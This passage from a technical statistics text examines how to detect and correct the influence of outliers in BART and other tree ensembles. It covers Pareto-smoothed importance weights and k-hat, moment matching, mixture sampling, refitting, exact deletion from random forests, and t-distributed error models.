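The theorem applies to linear regression, and the same paper has similar results for the reaction curve and logistic regression. None of these results covers BART, where the splits vary between draws. But BART is linear once its splits are known, and Epifani and colleagues suggest checking such models by applying the linear conditions at every value of the remaining parameters. If the variance is infinite for a set of these values with positive posterior probability, it is infinite overall.

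This argument gives a discouraging answer for BART, because every allowed set of trees has positive posterior probability and a single bad set is enough. Suppose an observation has at least five others on each side of it along some input, and the software allows splits just below and just above it. One tree can use the lower split and another the upper split, while the remaining 198 trees have no splits. Every leaf then has enough observations, even after the removal.

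The sum of the two trees has one value below the observation, another above it, and a third at the observation itself that can vary independently of the other two, so the observation's leverage is 1 if we ignore the prior on leaf values. The third value can be so far from the observed response that the observation's squared residual exceeds all the others combined, which gives the weights infinite variance. This holds for ordinary observations as well as outliers.

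However, the draws responsible for the infinite variance have a noise level near zero and a single residual larger than all the others combined. With 100 observations, no realistic run would include such a draw, so the infinite variance is as uninformative here as the infinite divergences caused by BART's minimum leaf size. A finite variance isn't much reassurance either. In the example of a single leaf of five with a residual of 5 and known noise, the weights have finite variance, but only about three draws in 1,000 lie beyond the corrected average. A practical check therefore has to look at the weights from the actual run.

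### Pareto smoothing and k-hat

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, base such a check on the largest weights. Beyond a high enough threshold, the tails of most common distributions resemble a generalized Pareto distribution. In this distribution the chance that a weight exceeds the threshold by more than $t$ is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{kt}{s}\Big)^{-1/k},$$

where $s$ sets the scale and $k$ the heaviness of the tail. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 1/2, and the mean if $k$ is below 1.

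With $S$ draws, the method fits this distribution to the largest $3\sqrt S$ weights, or to the largest fifth if that is fewer. For 1,000 draws, that is the largest 95. It then replaces those weights, in order of size, with the values expected under the fitted distribution, and caps them at the largest original weight. This smoothing reduces the effect of a single extreme draw but introduces some bias. The estimated shape, Pareto k-hat, shows whether to trust the result.

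Vehtari and colleagues based the threshold of 0.7 on simulations that measured how fast the error fell as they added draws. With independent draws from the target distribution, halving the error takes four times as many draws. At the rates they observed, it takes about five times as many when k-hat is 0.5 and ten times as many when it is 0.7. The slowdown is gradual, even at 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite. Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical and the error estimates were unreliable.

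For a leaf with known noise, the tail shape approaches the leverage, $1/n$, as the number of draws goes to infinity. A run of realistic length gives a different value. The last column below gives a rough estimate of it, calculated from the expected spacing of the largest weights.

| Leaf size | Residual | Tail shape in the limit | Approximate k-hat from 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
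| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The limit depends only on leverage, but k-hat also rises with the residual, which makes it more useful as a warning. *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a guide to software that computes k-hat, recommends using it even when theory guarantees a finite variance, because a limited number of draws can behave as if the variance were infinite.

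K-hat works unchanged for trees because it needs only one weight per draw. In the earlier Friedman simulation with 200 trees and 100 observations, the planted point raised the error near it from 1.01 to 1.77. If it did so by shifting nearby predictions, the shift was roughly 1.5, or 0.3 of the point's own displacement of 5. A leverage of 0.3 and a residual of 3.5 would give a k-hat of about 0.9. Reweighting still achieved 64% of the improvement from refitting. Reweighting can therefore help even when k-hat is above 0.7, but the analyst can't tell from the weights how much of the distortion remains.

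A low k-hat can also be misleading in BART, because the run may have missed trees that matter once the suspect observation is removed. Suppose one set of splits has a posterior probability of 99.9% and gives the suspect response a density of 0.4, while another has a probability of 0.1% and gives that response a density of 0.0001. Removing the observation raises the second set's probability to 80%, but 37% of runs with 1,000 independent draws would not include it. All the weights in such a run would be equal, so reweighting would change nothing and no diagnostic based on the weights could detect the problem. Successive BART draws are correlated, which makes a miss more likely.

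With local reweighting, k-hat describes the weights inside the region but doesn't measure the error from using a weight of 1 outside it. When each draw has its own region, the set of weights also differs from input to input, so each prediction needs its own k-hat.

The same weights can be reliable for one prediction but not another, so Vehtari and colleagues suggest also computing k-hat for the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, $g$. If $g$ can be zero, they multiply the weight by $\sqrt{1+g^2}$ instead. For BART, $g$ would be the prediction at one input.

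### Moment matching

Moment matching can help when the draws are in the wrong place. It uses the weights to estimate the mean of the posterior without the observation, shifts every draw so that their unweighted average equals that mean, and recomputes the weights. If k-hat is still too high, it also rescales the draws to match the estimated variances and finally the correlations.

In the leaf of five observations with a residual of 3, the correct shift is 0.75. It would raise the effective sample size from 23 to 968 out of 1,000, since only the small difference in spread would remain. But the method has to estimate the shift from the original weights, with a sampling error of about 0.29. An error of that size would still leave about 550 effective draws, so the new weights would look reliable despite the error.

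Vehtari and Bockting (2026) found in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that moment matching often lowered k-hat without improving the estimate. They think this probably happens because the method fits the shift to the same draws it then reweights. When they used half the draws for each step, the bias disappeared, but the variance grew so much that the total error didn't fall.

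A more basic obstacle with trees is that moment matching can shift numbers, such as leaf values and noise levels, but not splits. There is no average of a tree that splits on $x_1$ and a tree that splits on $x_2$, and different draws have different numbers of leaves. Moment matching could adjust the leaf values within one set of splits, but a BART run with 200 trees rarely draws exactly the same set twice.

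The software can average out the leaf values instead of shifting them, however, because they have a joint normal distribution given the splits and the noise level. It can calculate the density of the suspect response given a draw's splits, its noise level and all the other responses, without using the sampled leaf values. The draw's new weight is one over that density. The software then samples new leaf values from their normal distribution, calculated without the suspect observation. In the one-leaf example with known noise, every draw would get the same weight and the problem would disappear.

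Vehtari and Bockting tested the same idea on hierarchical models, leaving out whole groups of observations. In eight of nine models, Pareto smoothing had a bias of between 7 and 340 units on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over each group's own parameters reduced that bias to at most 0.38. In BART, the weights would still vary with the splits and the noise level, and the method couldn't recover trees that the sampler had missed. Each draw would also require solving a system of equations with several hundred leaf values. Someone would have to test whether the benefit carries over to trees.

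### Mixture importance sampling

A different approach is to run the sampler again, but on a distribution that already covers the posteriors without each observation. Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, use a mixture of all of them:

$$q(\Theta) \propto p(\Theta \mid Y)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{f(y_j\mid\Theta)}.$$

To estimate what the model would predict without observation $i$, each draw from this mixture gets the weight

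$$\frac{1/f(y_i\mid\Theta)}{\sum_j 1/f(y_j\mid\Theta)}.$$

If the inverse densities of all observations in a draw add up to 500 and the suspect's is 100, the draw's weight for removing the suspect is 0.2. The weight is a share of a total, so it can never exceed 1. Silva and Zanella prove that the resulting estimates of each observation's CPO have finite variance under very weak conditions. One extra run is enough for all $n$ observations, and in their experiments with Stan, a general-purpose program for Bayesian models, it took about as long as the original fit.

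Standard BART software can't sample from this mixture directly. It relies on formulas that hold when the responses contribute a product of normal densities, and the mixture's sum over observations doesn't have that form. But Silva and Zanella also describe the mixture as a joint distribution over the model and the identity of one omitted observation, which suggests a workable sampler. Each iteration leaves out one observation and runs an ordinary BART cycle on the rest, then chooses the next observation to leave out with probability proportional to its inverse density under the current trees.

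Such a sampler is still an untested proposal. It would need the same prior throughout, and it could never omit an observation whose removal would leave a leaf too small. It would also move between different sets of trees as slowly as ordinary BART does.

The mixture takes more draws from posteriors that leave out observations the model predicts badly. With 100 observations and one low-leverage outlier five noise standard deviations from the fit, more than 99% of the draws would come from the posterior without the outlier. The extra run would then be almost the same as a refit without the outlier, leaving few draws for studying the other 99 observations. If the analyst already knows which observation to remove, a refit is simpler. The mixture is more useful for screening a whole data set.

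Vehtari and Bockting developed a balanced version for data sets in which a few observations dominate the mixture. It multiplies each inverse density by a first estimate of that observation's CPO, so all observations get about the same share of the draws. In a model of sleep data, the largest share fell from 99.8% to 1.5%, and the error on the log scale fell from 4.4 to 0.5.

### Tests on 37 combinations of models and data

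Vehtari and Bockting compared these methods on 37 combinations of models and data, running each 100 times with 4,000 draws per run. They started from 24 models, most of them hierarchical, and repeated 13 with group parameters averaged out. They removed single observations in some cases and whole groups, such as all the measurements of one person, in others.

They estimated the model's total predictive score, which is the sum of the log CPOs. They measured errors in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and accepted a result if its estimated error was below 1 nat and it passed any further checks for that method. An error of 1 nat in the total corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the product of the CPOs.

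| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Pareto smoothing | Error below 1 nat on 14 of 35 combinations; accurate when every k-hat was at most 0.7 |
| Moment matching | Improved some estimates and made others worse |
| Mixture importance sampling | Error below 1 nat on 18 of the same 35 |
| Balanced mixture | Lower error than the standard mixture on 27 of 36 |
| Refitting without each observation or group | Error below 1 nat on 18 of the 24 original models |

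These shares don't measure how often the methods fail in practice, because Vehtari and Bockting chose difficult cases. The results support using k-hat as a warning. In six of the original models, Pareto smoothing had an estimated error below 1 nat but a true error of 1.1 to 3.4 nats, and only k-hat revealed the problem. When k-hat was above 0.7, the predicted bias was usually 4 to 17 times too small. The k-hat check was also strict, since it rejected most runs for two models that Pareto smoothing handled well.

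Moment matching reduced the error from 61 to 1.3 nats in one model but raised it from 2.2 to 3.7 in another. Vehtari and Bockting recommend using it only to check whether the original estimate is believable, but results that passed this check were sometimes wrong by up to 2.6 nats. The standard mixture failed in every original model from which they removed whole groups. This matters for a cluster of outliers because an analyst would also have to remove them together.

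### Why a refit can give the wrong score

Refitting without an observation avoids importance weights, but in one Poisson regression it gave a total score that was 78 nats too low, and still 69 nats too low with four times as many draws. The error arises when the software scores the omitted observation by averaging the density of that response over the new draws and then taking the logarithm. The averaged density is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average.

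For an outlier the difference can be large. Suppose one draw in 10,000 gives the omitted response a density of 0.001 and the rest give it one in a billion. The true average density is about one in ten million, and its logarithm is −16.1. About 90% of runs with 1,000 draws contain none of the rare draws and give a score of −20.7. The others give about −13.8 or slightly more. The average score is about −20.1, which is 4 nats too low.

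Reweighting the full-data draws gives a bias in the opposite direction. In the same Poisson regression, Pareto smoothing gave a score 61 nats too high. In outlier detection, the CPO calculated from the original BART draws therefore tends to understate how surprising an extreme response is, while the CPO from a refit tends to overstate it.

Vehtari and Bockting's solution, the CV bridge, combines the two sets of draws in a way that limits the contribution of any single draw. Its estimates were accurate enough to serve as reference values for 21 of the 24 original models. The bridge could also be used for BART if the refit keeps the same prior, because it needs only the density of the suspect response in each draw and a check that the tree remains possible without that observation. It fails if the two posteriors hardly overlap. Shifting the draws sometimes solved this problem in the study,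 but that can't be done with trees.

### What this means for a local prediction

None of the 37 combinations uses trees, and Vehtari and Bockting studied total scores, not predictions near one removed observation. Refitting biases the score of the omitted response downward, but it doesn't bias the refitted model's predictions at other inputs in this way, because those are plain averages with no logarithm. A refit is therefore still the right standard for judging a local correction, provided the sampler has run long enough.

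A total score also adds up errors from every observation, so it can fail because of one unrelated to the prediction of interest. Conversely, an error below 1 nat doesn't show that a predicted heat content is accurate to within half a megajoule. To check that, an analyst needs the k-hat and the sampling error of the prediction itself. The published k-hat threshold of 0.7 is meant for more than about 2,000 draws, but many BART analyses keep only 1,000.

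The weights may fail because of the noise model rather than the removed observation. In the study, Pareto smoothing, the mixture and refitting all failed on a data set of cockroach counts when the model assumed Poisson noise, which is too narrow for those counts. With a negative binomial model, which allows more spread, every method came within about 1 nat of the reference. BART's normal noise is similarly narrow for data with occasional extreme responses, and a better noise model could make the outlier matter less and reduce the need to remove it.

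## Refitting, exact deletion and outlier-resistant models as alternatives

A correction helps only if the model would be better without the flagged observation, which is often not the case. The observation may be an error, a rare but true case, or the only evidence in a sparse region. All three can have the same influence score, so the analyst has to check the original record, the units and other records from the same source before correcting the model.

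### Whether to correct at all

If the response is an error, the best remedy is to correct it. If nobody can recover the correct value, the analyst should remove the observation and look for others with the same fault. A meter that misread one fuel sample may have misread others that day, including some whose readings look normal.

A rare but true case should usually stay in the training data. A forest's prediction is a weighted average of training responses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the three highest responses are 34, 35 and 36, and no other exceeds 30, a forest trained without those three will be at least 5 too low for any new case with a true value of 35. BART has no strict upper limit, but its predictions are constant beyond the outermost splits, so it would also tend to predict such cases too low.

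Removing true extremes also biases averages. If 95% of similar cases cost 10 and the other 5% cost 30, and no input shows which is which, the average cost is 11. A model trained without the expensive cases predicts 10, so a budget based on it falls 9% short. The analyst won't notice if the same rule also removes extremes from the test data. Uncertainty intervals also become too narrow. With clean normal noise, removing every residual beyond $2\sigma$ lowers the estimated noise standard deviation by 12%, and intervals meant to cover 95% of new responses cover about 92%. It is better to keep rare cases and improve the model, perhaps with an input that identifies them or a noise distribution that allows for them.

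In a sparse region, removing an observation can replace a prediction based on one nearby observation with a prediction based on more distant ones, which may be worse. BART's infinite diagnostic values often mark such observations. The best response is to collect more data nearby. Until then, the analyst can report the prediction with and without the observation to show how much it depends on that single record.

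### Refitting without the flagged observations

A refit trains the same model on the remaining data. It updates the splits, the leaf values, the noise level and any prior scales that depend on the data, and these updates apply to predictions at every input. In the biomass test, refitting also reduced the error more than reweighting did.

Refitting is often quick. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for several boosting libraries on a single processor thread. LightGBM took 0.1 seconds to train on 2,785 abalone and 211 seconds on 5.5 million simulated particle collisions from the HIGGS data set. BART is slower, but an analyst who has decided which observations to remove needs only one more run. Refitting becomes slow when the analyst wants a separate score for every observation.

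The sampler's starting point also affects computing time. The BART package in *StochTree* begins with a fast, greedy algorithm that regrows each tree from its root in every iteration. By default it runs ten of these iterations and then 100 cycles of the ordinary sampler, which settles sooner because it starts from good trees. The package can also restart from a saved draw. This is riskier when the deleted observation is influential, because the old trees may contain splits that exist only because of that observation, and the sampler may be slow to remove them. Growing new trees from the data without that observation avoids this problem.

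### Exact deletion from random forests

Privacy laws have created demand for methods that delete a person's data from a trained model without retraining it. The same methods can remove an outlier. Deletion is exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the observation. The definition uses a distribution because training a forest involves random choices.

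*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) achieves exact deletion with DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests. Training evaluates only a random sample of possible splits at each node, typically 5 to 25 thresholds per input. For each threshold, the node stores the number of observations on either side and how many of them have a positive label. Each leaf stores a list of its training observations.

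To delete an observation, the software follows it down each tree, subtracts it from the stored counts and uses the new counts to rescore the candidate splits. If the current split is still the best, the software moves on to the next node. If another split now scores higher, the software collects the remaining observations from the leaves below and rebuilds that part of the tree.

Suppose a node holds ten observations, five of them positive, and has stored two candidate splits. The tree scores each split by its Gini impurity, where lower is better. This is the chance that two random draws from the same side have different labels, averaged over the two sides in proportion to their size. The deleted observation is positive and lies on the left of the first split and the right of the second.

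| Split | Left side before | Impurity before | Left side after | Impurity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On $x_1$ | 5, of which 4 positive | 0.320 | 4, of which 3 positive | 0.344 |
| On $x_2$ | 2, both positive | 0.375 | 2, both positive | 0.317 |

The split on $x_2$ is now better, so the software rebuilds the tree from this node down. It compared the splits using only the counts, without going through the training data.

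To keep the result exact, the software samples a new threshold when a deletion makes a stored one invalid. The top layers of a tree can also use completely random splits, which save time because they need rebuilding only if one side becomes empty. Those layers hold the most data and would take the longest to rebuild.

Brophy and Lowd measured speed by counting how many observations they could delete in the time of one full retraining. Across 14 binary classification data sets, the geometric mean was 257 for randomly chosen observations, with a range from 6 to 12,232. In a harder test, they repeatedly drew 1,000 candidates and deleted the one that forced the most rebuilding, and the mean fell to 52. Influential observations are more likely to change splits, so the second figure may be the better guide to how quickly outliers can be deleted.

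With random top layers, the mean for random deletions rose to as much as 1,272, but predictions were slightly less accurate. On HIGGS, retraining took 1.3 hours and a deletion took 0.28 seconds on average. However, counting the training data, a DaRE forest without random layers needed 6 to 26 times as much memory as an ordinary forest.

Besides being faster than refitting, exact deletion measures influence with less random noise. The forests before and after a deletion share every part that the software did not rebuild, so most of the random variation that separates two refits cancels when the forests are compared.

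### Faster successors and approximate deletion

*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes exact deletion faster by placing each observation in only a fraction $q$ of the trees. With $q = 0.1$, a deletion affects a tenth of the trees, and each of those holds a tenth of the data, so even rebuilding them completely takes a hundredth of the work. The software can also postpone rebuilding by marking a node as out of date and rebuilding only the path that a later prediction needs.

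The method reportedly deletes observations 4,000 to 1,500,000 times faster than retraining, and 22 to 523 times faster than DaRE. The first comparison favors the method, because the retrained forest had every observation in every tree. Retraining the method's own, smaller trees would take a fifth or a tenth as long, depending on $q$, which would reduce the gain by the same factor. The method did not lose accuracy, and with $q = 0.2$ it was the most accurate or tied for most accurate on six of nine data sets.

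Placing each observation in only a few trees also protects against outliers, even before they are deleted. If each observation is in a tenth of the trees ($q = 0.1$), its leverage can't exceed about 0.1, compared with about 0.63 in a fully grown bootstrap forest. In regression, removing the observation could then move a prediction by at most about a tenth of the response range.

Both teams tested only binary classification. The approach should extend to regression, since the CART gain depends only on the count and sum of the responses on each side of a split, which are just as easy to store. A bigger obstacle is that the forest has to be set up for deletions before it is trained. Zhang and Ting (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* that these techniques can't remove an observation from an ordinary forest that has already been trained. An analyst who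 finds a bad response in such a forest's training data has to retrain the forest at least once.

Exact deletion is harder in boosted trees, because each change affects the later trees. Lin and colleagues update the trees in place, but only approximately. At each node, their method samples about a tenth of the possible splits and keeps the current one if it is still in the top tenth of that sample (the top 11 of 103 at their default settings). On HIGGS, deleting one observation took 3.4 seconds, compared with 177 seconds to train their model. Deleting 1% of the data took 81 seconds, so most of the speed advantage was lost.

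This tolerance is a weakness when the aim is to undo an outlier's effect. If an outlier raised a split from fifth place to first, the method would keep that split after deleting the outlier. Lin and colleagues also planted training examples with a trigger pattern that made the model predict a chosen class, then deleted those examples. On the Letter data set, the trigger worked on 100% of test cases before deletion and 3.5% afterwards, compared with 1.4% for a model trained without the planted examples. On all four data sets, the trigger's success rate after deletion stayed slightly above the rate for a model trained without them.

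Other recent methods have different aims. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (Magalhães, Maia et al., 2026) reports fast deletion with performance close to the original model's. When the deleted case is an outlier, the comparison should be with a refit, because the outlier distorted the original model. *FUTURE* (2025) describes a method that pushes predictions for deleted cases towards equal probabilities for every label. If a deleted case was mislabelled but had 50 correctly labelled neighbours, a refit would predict the correct label with near certainty, so equal probabilities are the wrong target for correcting errors.

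### BART with t-distributed errors

The methods so far require someone to choose what to remove. An outlier-resistant model instead changes the noise distribution. The t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, especially when its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, are low. Under normal noise, a response five noise standard deviations from the curve is so improbable that the fitted curve may shift towards it, whereas a model with t noise can treat the response as a large error.

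*StochTree* implements this by giving each observation its own noise variance $\phi_i$:

$$Y_i \sim N\big(f(x_i),\, \phi_i\big), \qquad \phi_i \sim \text{IG}\Big(\frac{\nu}{2},\, \frac{\nu\sigma^2}{2}\Big),$$

where IG is the inverse gamma distribution. Averaging over $\phi_i$ gives t-distributed noise with scale $\sigma$. In each cycle, the sampler updates the trees with less weight on observations that have a high variance. It then draws a new variance for each observation from its current residual $e_i$, and finally updates the overall scale. Relative to $1/\sigma^2$, the average weight of an observation with that residual is

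$$w_i = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + (e_i/\sigma)^2}.$$

Multiplying the weight by the residual shows how strongly an observation pulls the fit towards itself. These are the values for $\nu = 4$:

| Residual in units of $\sigma$ | Weight | Pull with t errors | Pull with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 5 |
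| 10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 10 |

With normal errors, an observation's pull on its leaf's value grows without limit as its residual increases, while with t errors it peaks at a residual of $2\sigma$ and then declines. Suppose a leaf holds four responses of 0 and one of 5, with $\sigma = 1$ and a flat prior. The normal model gives the leaf a value of 1, while the most probable value under the t model is 0.18. If the last response is 20 instead, the value rises to 4 under the normal model and falls to 0.05 under the t model.

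The *StochTree* demonstration uses the Friedman function with t-distributed noise that has two degrees of freedom and a scale of 3. About 4% of such errors exceed five times the scale, compared with about one in 1.7 million for normal noise. BART with t errors estimated the function more accurately than standard BART. The paper shows this only in plots, and the test favours the t model because the simulated noise comes from the same family. The demonstration doesn't cover the case of one bad response in otherwise normal data.

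*StochTree* also notes that standard BART usually predicts well with non-normal noise, unless the tails are extremely heavy. Users who need t-distributed errors must write their own sampling loop with the package's low-level functions. Another outlier-resistant model, in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits*, averages over trees instead of summing them. In that paper's simulations, interval coverage was 94% with normal noise and 92% with Cauchy noise.

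Using t-distributed errors doesn't protect against every kind of outlier. If five or more bad responses lie close together, the trees can put them in their own leaf, where their residuals are small and their weights are high. The same can happen with a single outlier if the trees isolate it early in the run, because the sampler may then take a long time to reach trees that don't isolate it. The model also downweights extreme responses that are correct. In the earlier cost example, it would predict close to 10 when the true average is 11.

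### Proofs that an extreme outlier loses its effect

For linear models with heavy-tailed errors, theory supports the claim that an outlier's pull on the fit declines as it becomes more extreme. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) illustrates this with 20 observations along a line of slope 1, moving the last response increasingly far up. The normal model's estimated slope keeps rising, by about 1.4 for every 100 units the response moves under least squares, while the t model's slope does not keep rising with the outlier.

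Gagnon then analyses what happens to the posterior as the outliers move towards infinity and the other responses stay fixed. The analysis covers error distributions whose tails fall off slowly enough, including the t distribution. The reason is visible in the density. For a response $y$ far from its fitted value $\mu$,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, f\Big(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big) \approx C\,\frac{\sigma^{\nu}}{|y|^{\nu+1}},$$

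where $f$ is the t density and $C$ is a constant. The fitted value has dropped out, so the outlier no longer favours one fit over another. The factor $\sigma^\nu$ remains, which means that the outlier still raises the estimated noise scale. But the increase no longer depends on how far away the outlier is, and with 100 observations and $\nu = 4$ it is only a few per cent.

*Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global—local shrinkage priors* (Arashi, 2026) proves a related result for linear models with many inputs and several responses. Under t errors, the effect of a single outlier on the average coefficients tends to zero as the outlier moves away. Both results concern limits, and an outlier at $3\sigma$ still has nearly the maximum pull. Gagnon adds that an outlier with extreme inputs has to lie further out before its effect fades, and such points often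 have the most leverage.

Neither proof covers BART. With its trees fixed, BART is a linear model in its leaf values, so a similar result seems plausible. But BART's default leaf prior keeps widening as an outlier becomes more extreme, whatever the noise distribution. A BART model that relies on t errors therefore also needs a prior scale that doesn't grow with the outlier, such as one based on the range of the middle 95% of responses.

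### Resistant models or reweighting

An outlier-resistant model downweights every surprising response during training, so observations don't need to be flagged first. Reweighting is applied after training to correct for chosen observations, and it does not change the fitted model.

The t model is more suitable when there may be many outliers, or when nobody will inspect each new fit. It also avoids a hard cut-off. In the Friedman simulation, wrongly flagged observations halved the benefit of reweighting. With t errors, a clean observation at $2\sigma$ keeps a weight of 0.63 instead of losing all of it. The disadvantages, as Gagnon notes for linear regression, are more computation and less precise estimates when the data contain no outliers.

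Reweighting makes more sense when the analyst knows that a particular record is wrong and the fitted model has to stay in use, perhaps because others have already validated it. True extremes elsewhere keep their full weight. A t model can still give a known error at $3\sigma$ a weight of 0.38, when the right weight is zero. Reweighting also shows how much a prediction depends on one record, which a resistant model doesn't.

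Case-deletion reweighting can also be combined with a t model. Suppose two draws have the same noise scale but miss the suspect response by $5\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The first draw's case-deletion weight is about 163,000 times the second's under normal noise, but 81 times under t noise with $\nu = 4$. Reweighting a t model should therefore leave more usable draws, although nobody seems to have tested this with BART.

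| Method | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | One training run for each set of observations removed | Random variation between runs can hide small effects; too slow for scoring every observation in a large data set |
| Exact deletion | A small fraction of a retraining per deletion; 6 to 26 times the memory for DaRE | Needs a specially built forest; doesn't apply to BART; can be slow when high splits change |
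| Global reweighting | One weight per existing draw | A few draws dominate; distant predictions get worse |
| Local reweighting | The same weights, plus the bounds of a region | Unreliable for very influential observations; misses effects outside the region; predictions may not fit one posterior |
| Mixture sampling | About one extra sampler run for all observations | No standard BART software; one outlier can take nearly all the draws; often fails for whole groups |
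| T-distributed errors | One training run with an extra variance per observation; custom code | Downweights true extremes; can fit clusters of outliers; less precise on clean data |
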